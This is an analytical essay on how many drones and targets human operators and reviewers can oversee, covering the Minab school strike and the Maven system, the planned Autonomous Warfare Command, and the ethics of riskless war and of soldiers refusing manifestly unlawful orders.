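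In practice an operator can supervise fewer drones, because drones have to wait for the operator's attention. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell showed this in a 2008 paper, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs*. When they added waiting times to their model, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation and took time to notice that a drone needed them. The predicted number fell by 36 per cent even when the drones acted by themselves unless the operator objected, which is roughly what "on the loop" means.

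The limit also depends on the task. In an earlier experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, people redirected missiles in flight to new targets. They coped with 8 or 12 missiles but did significantly worse with 16. Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that one person could supervise a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots in a US military research exercise. The supervisor's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time.

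These results are compatible because an operator can send forty robots to search a street with one order, but has to check the facts about each of forty possible targets separately. If the ten drones above each find a vehicle in the same minute and the operator needs 90 seconds to examine each one, the last drone waits more than 13 minutes, and the vehicle may have left by then. To shorten this wait, an army can add operators or let the drones choose targets themselves, which makes them autonomous weapons. If the drones choose, the army can assign almost any number of them to one operator, because the operator no longer examines any targets.

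### How many drones Ukraine uses

The Pentagon's technology chief says Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million drones this year. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives an estimate that drones account for 70 per cent of Russian casualties, but does not name its source.

Ten million drones a year is about 27,400 a day. If every one of them flew, and a team of six managed only four flights a day, Ukraine would need about 41,000 people on duty, before allowing for rest days. That is a heavy burden for an army short of soldiers, but it is conceivable. Annual production is therefore a poor guide to whether people can keep choosing the targets. It would be harder to keep individual pilots in control if several hundred drones arrived over one place in the same ten minutes, because the pilots would all have to be available at once, with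 enough radio channels for all of them.

### A shift of twenty reviewers

The second ratio is easier to calculate. In a hypothetical headquarters, twenty reviewers on a twelve-hour shift have a combined 14,400 minutes if nobody takes a break.

| Targets in the shift | Person-minutes per target | Time for each person if three must check every target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 48 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 4.8 minutes |
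| 10,000 | 1.44 | 29 seconds |

More targets lead to more wrongful attacks because reviewers have more errors to find and less time to find each one. In a hypothetical case, 2 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors when they have nearly five minutes per target but 20 per cent when they have 29 seconds. If they review 1,000 targets at the slower pace, 8 errors would get through. If they review 10,000 at the faster pace, 160 would, twenty times as many.

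The example assumes that all the checking happens on the day of the attack. A staff that starts six months earlier has far more time, at least for fixed targets such as bridges and barracks. But information goes out of date, so someone has to check the targets again shortly before the attack, and a rushed headquarters is likely to shorten that second check.

### The campaign against Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. This figure comes from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times that relies heavily on unnamed officials. The Pentagon later reported hitting 13,000 targets in the first weeks, according to the Russian site 72news.ru, summarising The Atlantic. If "the first weeks" means four weeks, the average is about 460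 targets a day.

Neither figure gives the number of targets per reviewer. The Pentagon hasn't published how many people checked the list, how long they took or how many proposals they rejected. Many of the targets must also have been in its files for years.

The work centred on the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff plan and coordinate operations, from choosing targets to directing forces. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg.

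The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and ranking targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. On this evidence, Maven was a decision-support system, like Anthropic's Claude in the same campaign.

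### What is known about the Minab strike

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the two as one compound. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (2026) reported for CNN, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. A picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. Centcom nevertheless based its coordinates on old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to sources whom the Pentagon had briefed on its preliminary findings.

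Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Centcom, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The Pentagon has not released the report. What the public knows of it comes mostly from the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and they described a series of failures:

- One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database for targeting.
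- The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for settling the target list.
- The site went into Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out among the recommended targets for the first day.
- Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why.
- Nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut several of those teams by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one.

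None of this shows that AI chose to attack a school. The school had been misclassified before Maven became part of the planning, and people approved the target. The New Indian Express also concludes that the reporting doesn't establish an independent decision by AI. The officials make the narrower claim that staff relied too much on software to catch a mistake in the data. Palantir responds that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both sides have an interest in where the blame falls, and outsiders can't check either account without the report.

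A military can make this kind of error without AI or a long target list. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which CIA officers had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. Their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. It was the only target the CIA nominated in the whole campaign, so each reviewer had very few targets to check.

In the Minab case, a reviewer with a recent satellite picture might have noticed the problem in under a minute, but extra time would not have helped one who saw only the database entry. The number of targets matters because it affects whether anyone opens the picture. The officials Bloomberg cited blame the compressed schedule, along with the bad data and the staff cuts, and nothing published separates the effects. It is also unclear whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have caught the problem.

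UN investigators said in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

Officials told Bloomberg that the American inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon says it is still going on. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By late November, the government had still not said what caused the strike. The House version of the defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon can put off that deadline by saying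 the report isn't complete.

### Can more computing mean more checks?

The targeting experts who hope for automatic checks against public maps see more software as part of the remedy. Software that can propose 10,000 targets can also check all of them against maps, recent pictures and every note an analyst has left in another system, which no human staff could do in a day.

The invented headquarters shows how much a checking program could help. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 targets are schools, clinics or other protected places. The program catches 80 of them, misses 20 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other targets, producing 575 flags in all. If the twenty reviewers spend their whole shift on those, three people can each give every flagged target more than eight minutes, instead of 29 seconds. To do as well without the program, the reviewers would have to catch 80 of the 100 protected places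 at 29 seconds per target, which seems unlikely. But nobody looks at the 9,425 unflagged targets, so an army using this method could not honestly promise human review of every target.

There is some evidence that such checks are possible. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had caught or missed.

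The checking program needs independent data, because checking against the old database would only have repeated the error of listing the school as a naval facility. It also needs people to follow up the flags. A civilian-harm team with one member would have 75 seconds for each flag if it had to work through 575 in twelve hours.

Commanders could spend the time that faster computing saves on checks or on more targets. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 has new material on civilian harm, but it also includes the expectation that AI will "increase the tempo of operations", according to the Bloomberg story on NDTV. Before the attack on Iran, the Pentagon got faster software and cut the staff who looked for civilians. The attack then covered over 1,000 targets in a day. Computing can make time for more checks, but the record so far gives little reason to expect commanders to use it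 that way unprompted.

A commander could set the review time per target first and let that limit the number of attacks. If three people must each spend five minutes on every target, the twenty reviewers can clear 960 targets in a shift. Any others would wait until the next day, except those about to fire at someone.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is preparing to field far more weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic weapons for all the armed services. "Today we need both quality and quantity," he said. The United States has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and created the most recent, Space Command, in 2019.

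The new command is still only a plan. According to The National Law Review, President Trump can establish it himself and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate's defence policy bill contains its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with more limited purchasing powers. The start-up money depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). Each service is also to set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

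Nothing published so far settles who would approve attacks. According to a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained, the command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to deliver combat power while "winning the cost exchange", meaning that American weapons should cost less than what they destroy. The published wording does not mention engagement authority. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

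The most likely model is Special Operations Command, whose budget and purchasing powers Hegseth has cited. It trains and equips its forces, but by law the regional commander commands their missions unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise. If the new command works the same way, it would supply the drones, and Centcom or another regional headquarters would still decide on attacks with them. That would keep the present chain of command, but one four-star officer would be working to increase the number of weapons while another would have to find the people to supervise them and check their targets.

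The November memo addressed part of the staffing problem by requiring officials to direct the services by 4 December on career fields for robotics, which should produce more trained operators. The Army wants to field "autonomous fires", among other systems, by fiscal 2028. No published plan sets a maximum number of weapons per operator or specifies how many people will review targets. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, which does not list those authorities.

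## What changes when fewer soldiers are at risk

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is appealing partly because machines can go where soldiers would otherwise die. Hardly anyone objects to saving those lives, but critics worry that leaders will use force more readily, that attackers in no danger will take less care over whom they kill, and that machines will carry out orders soldiers would refuse. People often treat these worries as one, although the evidence for each is different.

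### Whether leaders use force more readily

The argument about leaders has four steps:

1. Voters dislike losing soldiers and may punish leaders who lose many.
2. Leaders who expect losses therefore hesitate to use force.
3. Uncrewed weapons let them use force with few losses or none.
4. So they will use force more often, including when they shouldn't.

According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ethics, Technology & War*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that states can be tempted to use drones more, and to relax the rules for using them, because drones carry little military risk and few political consequences. He believes the Obama administration relaxed its rules on targeted killing without a public debate.

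Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested the part of the argument about the public. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans online and gave each of them one of twelve invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied in whether the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and in whether its purpose was to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, or protect a government from violent overthrow. The drone stories said that no American personnel would be at risk.

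Participants expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They also supported drone attacks more than ground attacks, whatever the purpose, but the differences were small. Average support was just below "somewhat approve" for drones, and lower for the other methods but still above "somewhat disapprove". The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women. When the purpose was to stop mass killings, participants preferred piloted aircraft to drones, which Walsh and Schulzke could not explain.

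Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would rarely make an unpopular war popular. That seems right when a government first announces an attack. Their experiment is weaker evidence about opinion in the third year of a war, after the public has seen soldiers die. If losses turn people against a war mainly after they happen, weapons that prevent losses could affect how long a war lasts more than whether it starts. The experiment also measured what citizens think, and a leader who expects no casualties may not consult them. More willingness to use force is not always bad, and Walsh and Schulzke point out that it could make it easier to intervene against mass killing.

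### What happens when someone shoots down a drone

Losing equipment rather than people may also make a crisis less dangerous. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used an experiment to test whether the absence of a crew explains such differences.

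He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. In their scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. The aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone for four teams and a crewed aircraft with four people on board for the other three. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

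| What the teams recommended or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Military operation to recover remains or deal with wreckage | 1, only if easy | 2 |
| Desire to punish, out of anger | 0 | 2 |
| Worry that a weak response would harm America's reputation | 3 | 2 |
| Worry about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

Participants who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But an army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

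In Lin-Greenberg's war games, all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give those three the crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a piloted aircraft. This was true even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone don't explain the difference. His participants were all American and mostly military, and none had to answer to voters. The teams played against a script, so no live opponent could exploit their restraint.

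An opponent might well do so. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about his later book, says that states are also more willing to use drones in disputes in the first place. Drones may therefore cause more incidents while making each one less dangerous:

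**expected escalations = number of incidents × chance that each escalates**

In an invented example, crewed flights lead to two incidents a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of escalating, so the expected number of escalations is 0.2 a year. If drones led to ten incidents a year, that number would fall to 0.1 with a 1 per cent chance of escalation per incident, but rise to 0.3 with a 3 per cent chance. Neither experiment shows which case is closer to the truth, because neither measured how often states would send drones in a real dispute.

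### From remote pilots to autonomous weapons

Both experiments involved drones with human pilots. A pilot in Nevada flying a drone over Yemen is already safe, so letting the drone choose its own targets saves no further American lives. Walsh and Schulzke make the same point and conclude that autonomous drones would not increase support for force by lowering expected casualties.

Remote pilots are not always safe. Ukrainian drone crews usually work within range of Russian drones and artillery, and a weapon that needs no link to its operator might let them launch it and leave. Jamming could also block remotely piloted drones and force an army to choose between an autonomous weapon and an infantry assault. In that case, comparing autonomous weapons with ground troops is more relevant than comparing them with remotely piloted drones.

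Autonomy can also remove constraints on war other than casualties. A government short of trained pilots could launch a larger campaign if one person could supervise fifty drones. But the public might dislike weapons that choose their own targets, even if they put no soldiers at risk, and neither experiment tested this.

Lin-Greenberg's finding about lost machines probably applies to autonomous reconnaissance aircraft, since they also have no crew to avenge. But it is little evidence of how a state would respond to an autonomous weapon that killed its people. Their government might be just as angry whether or not the attacker had put anyone at risk. Restraint over a lost drone therefore doesn't resolve the danger of two automated forces firing at each other.

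### Whether an attacker must share the risk

A bomb-disposal team with a working robot should not send a person to cut the wire. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues similarly that if an attack is justified and a drone can carry it out as well as a piloted aircraft, ordering a pilot to risk death achieves nothing. The blog post *The Moral Case for Drones* (2012) quotes his conclusion that, other things being equal, "using such technology is, in fact, obligatory". *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Jenkins, 2014) quotes him describing drones as one more step in moving soldiers away from danger.

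In his own summary, printed in First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral*, Strawser says drones can be morally preferable if they are more discriminate than weapons that put their operators at greater risk. An autonomous munition that confuses grain lorries with launchers more often than a pilot would fails this condition. The duty also applies only to the side with a just cause, because sparing an aggressor's soldiers only makes aggression easier.

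Paul Kahn, an American legal scholar, thinks that removing the risk undermines the right to kill. (He is not the Kahn who studied automation bias.) He made this argument in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), and Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, sets out a version of it in detail:

1. Enemy soldiers are usually innocent of starting the war, so guilt can't be what makes it permissible to kill them.
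2. It is permissible because soldiers on both sides threaten each other, and each acts in self-defence.
3. A side that faces no risk isn't defending itself.
4. So it may no longer kill enemy soldiers merely because they are enemy soldiers.

For Kahn, riskless war must therefore become a kind of policing. Police officers need a reason to use force against a particular person, normally something that person has done or is about to do, and belonging to a group is not enough. An autonomous weapon that searches for anyone carrying a rifle would be among the worst tools for policing.

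One objection is that war has never required equal risk. An artillery crew may shell soldiers who cannot reach it, and humanitarian law allows attacks on sleeping enemy soldiers. Kaempf accepts that every army seeks an advantage, but replies that mutual risk has to exist between the two sides overall, not in every fight. His main example is the Kosovo war of 1999, in which no American died in combat.

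That answers the point about artillery but not a second objection, that people may also use force to defend others. NATO's pilots in Kosovo said they were protecting Kosovar civilians, who were in great danger even if the pilots were not. A Ukrainian who launches a drone from a safe cellar is likewise defending a country under attack. Kahn's argument is strongest against a powerful state that conducts a long campaign against people who threaten nobody at the time. It doesn't show that soldiers must put themselves in danger before they may fight.

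One-sided safety also creates a practical problem, because an enemy that can't hurt the other side's soldiers may instead attack drone operators on their way to work, or civilians. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke asks whether war will become "costless" in human terms as machines take over the front line, or will still require human sacrifice.

### Why a unit with no crew can wait

Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War, used to shout a warning before throwing a bomb into a cellar, in case civilians were sheltering there. The warning gave any German soldiers inside a chance to come out shooting. Walzer thinks Richards did what we should expect of any soldier. According to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, the dominant view in just war thinking is similarly that soldiers should accept greater risk to themselves rather than impose risk on civilians.

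A robot could shout the same warning and wait ten minutes for an answer without risking anyone's life. Its operator would not have to choose between saving a comrade and saving a family in the cellar. The radio programme Philosophy Talk reports a related argument from defenders of drones, that soldiers far from danger can stay calm and take their time rather than act out of fear.

Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at 20 metres a second, and the soldiers notice it at 200 metres. The car may be carrying a bomb, or the driver may not have seen the sign. If a bomb could kill the soldiers from 80 metres away, they have six seconds to decide before the car is within that range. If they stay well back and leave a robot at the barrier, they have ten seconds before the car reaches the robot. If the driver stops there, they can take as long as they like, though they may lose the robot if the car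 does carry a bomb.

The Kosovo war also shows how protecting a crew can endanger civilians. NATO generally kept its aircraft high to avoid Serbian air defences. In April 1999 its pilots bombed a convoy near Djakovica that they took for military vehicles, killing about 70 refugees. A drone could have flown lower for a better look without risking a crew.

A robot will hold its fire only if someone orders it to wait. An army that is short of robots may order them to shoot at anything that approaches, to protect the equipment. A commander who wants more targets may use the extra safety to attack more often instead of more carefully, as Walzer fears. With an autonomous weapon, someone has to make this choice earlier, when the software is designed. If the software treats every fast car as an attacker, the weapon will fire as quickly as a frightened soldier would, even though it has no life of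 its own to protect.

A good order would state what is worth losing the robot for. It could forbid the robot to fire merely to protect itself and allow it to fire only when people are in danger. Soldiers would be unlikely to accept such an order, because their right to self-defence protects a life, and there is much less reason to give equipment that right. The order would need an exception for a robot that guards people, since losing it might leave them exposed.

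### Soldiers who can refuse

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, but they must disobey manifestly unlawful ones, meaning orders that any ordinary person would recognise as criminal. Under the Rome Statute, a soldier accused of a war crime can use a superior's order as a defence only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The statute treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

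The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders is meant for orders such as "kill the prisoners". A pilot who thinks a bomb is slightly too large for a target near a clinic will rarely be able to call the order manifestly unlawful.

Israel's Border Police received an order of that kind on 29 October 1956, at the start of the Suez war. The army had moved the evening curfew earlier in several Arab villages in Israel, and Major Shmuel Malinki told his officers to shoot anyone outside after five o'clock. Many villagers were still working in the fields and could not have heard about the change. At Kafr Qasim, one platoon killed nearly fifty people, including women and children, as they came home. In most of the other villages, officers who had received the same order let the latecomers through.

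An Israeli military court convicted Malinki and several of his men in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it, a phrase Israeli lawyers still use. All the convicted men were nevertheless free by 1960.

Many people survived that evening because soldiers in other villages refused to shoot, but one platoon killed villagers in Kafr Qasim. If Malinki had instead placed automatic guns at the entrance to each village and set them to fire after five o'clock, they would have killed people in every village.

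A massacre by soldiers needs many people to go along with it, but a few people can launch autonomous weapons. If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 92 per cent among 50 soldiers but only 14 per cent in a crew of three. In reality soldiers copy each other, and one refusal may not stop the other 49. Even so, the soldier who refuses may warn the victims, argue with the others or report the crime. The American massacre at My Lai in 1968 became public largely because soldiers who had been there told Ron Ridenhour, another soldier, who wrote to members of Congress.

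### What could replace refusal

When a machine carries out the attack, people can still refuse to prepare it. A captain who wants to starve a town, for example, needs a technician to load a target profile that matches grain lorries, and the technician can refuse. But the technician may see only a file called "covered lorry" and not know where the munitions are going. If the staff divide the work finely enough, nobody in the chain will see that the order is manifestly unlawful. For refusal to work as a check, the army would have to tell the people who prepare a weapon where it will search and why.

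The Cove's article proposes that a second officer approve risky strikes. That approval would help here too, especially if the second officer does not depend on the first for promotion. So would a record of who changed the target profile. Neither measure would help much if the whole command wanted the crime committed.

Engineers can make a weapon reject any target on its no-strike list, whoever gives the order. This works for a hospital at a known address but not for prisoners in a field, because the software would have to recognise that they are prisoners. Whoever controls the software can also remove the restriction. Armies have good reason to fear a weapon that can refuse orders, since a fault or a hacker could make it reject lawful ones. NSPM-11's requirement that AI systems "respect the chain of command" seems to favour obedience, though it need not prevent a commander from blocking attacks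 on some targets in a way that subordinates can't override.

Soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered. In March 2006 American soldiers left their checkpoint near Mahmudiyah, in Iraq, raped a 14-year-old girl and murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. A machine doesn't commit rape, avenge a dead friend or kill a prisoner in a drunken rage. If soldiers commit most of an army's crimes on their own initiative, replacing some of them with machines could spare many civilians.

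This is a good reply, but whether it holds depends on the army. Machines may reduce the number of crimes where commanders respect the law but have trouble controlling angry troops. If the commanders are the criminals, replacing soldiers with machines removes people who might have obstructed them. A government buying autonomous weapons is likely to believe its army is in the first group, but it can't know who will be giving the orders in twenty years.

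### Ground robots in Ukraine

Replacing soldiers with robots is much harder on land than in the air. A wheeled robot gets stuck in mud, loses its radio link behind a hill and can't climb into a trench. Ukrainian units have used ground robots mostly to carry supplies, lay mines and bring back the wounded. These jobs can easily get a soldier killed, and most involve no decision to attack anyone.

In April 2026 President Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. That is about 240 a day along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres, or roughly one a day for every four kilometres. Although this is a large number for a new technology, it is small for an army that has to supply every position on that front. The count doesn't show how many soldiers would otherwise have gone, or how many of the robots were armed.

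In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones. The machines still had human operators who could have refused an order, but those operators were further from its consequences than infantry would have been.

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that it had taken a Russian position in the Kharkiv region without sending in infantry. According to the brigade, one robot carrying explosives blew up at the entrance to a dugout. As a second approached, the Russians inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators saw it, did not set off the second charge, and used a drone to lead the prisoners to Ukrainian lines.
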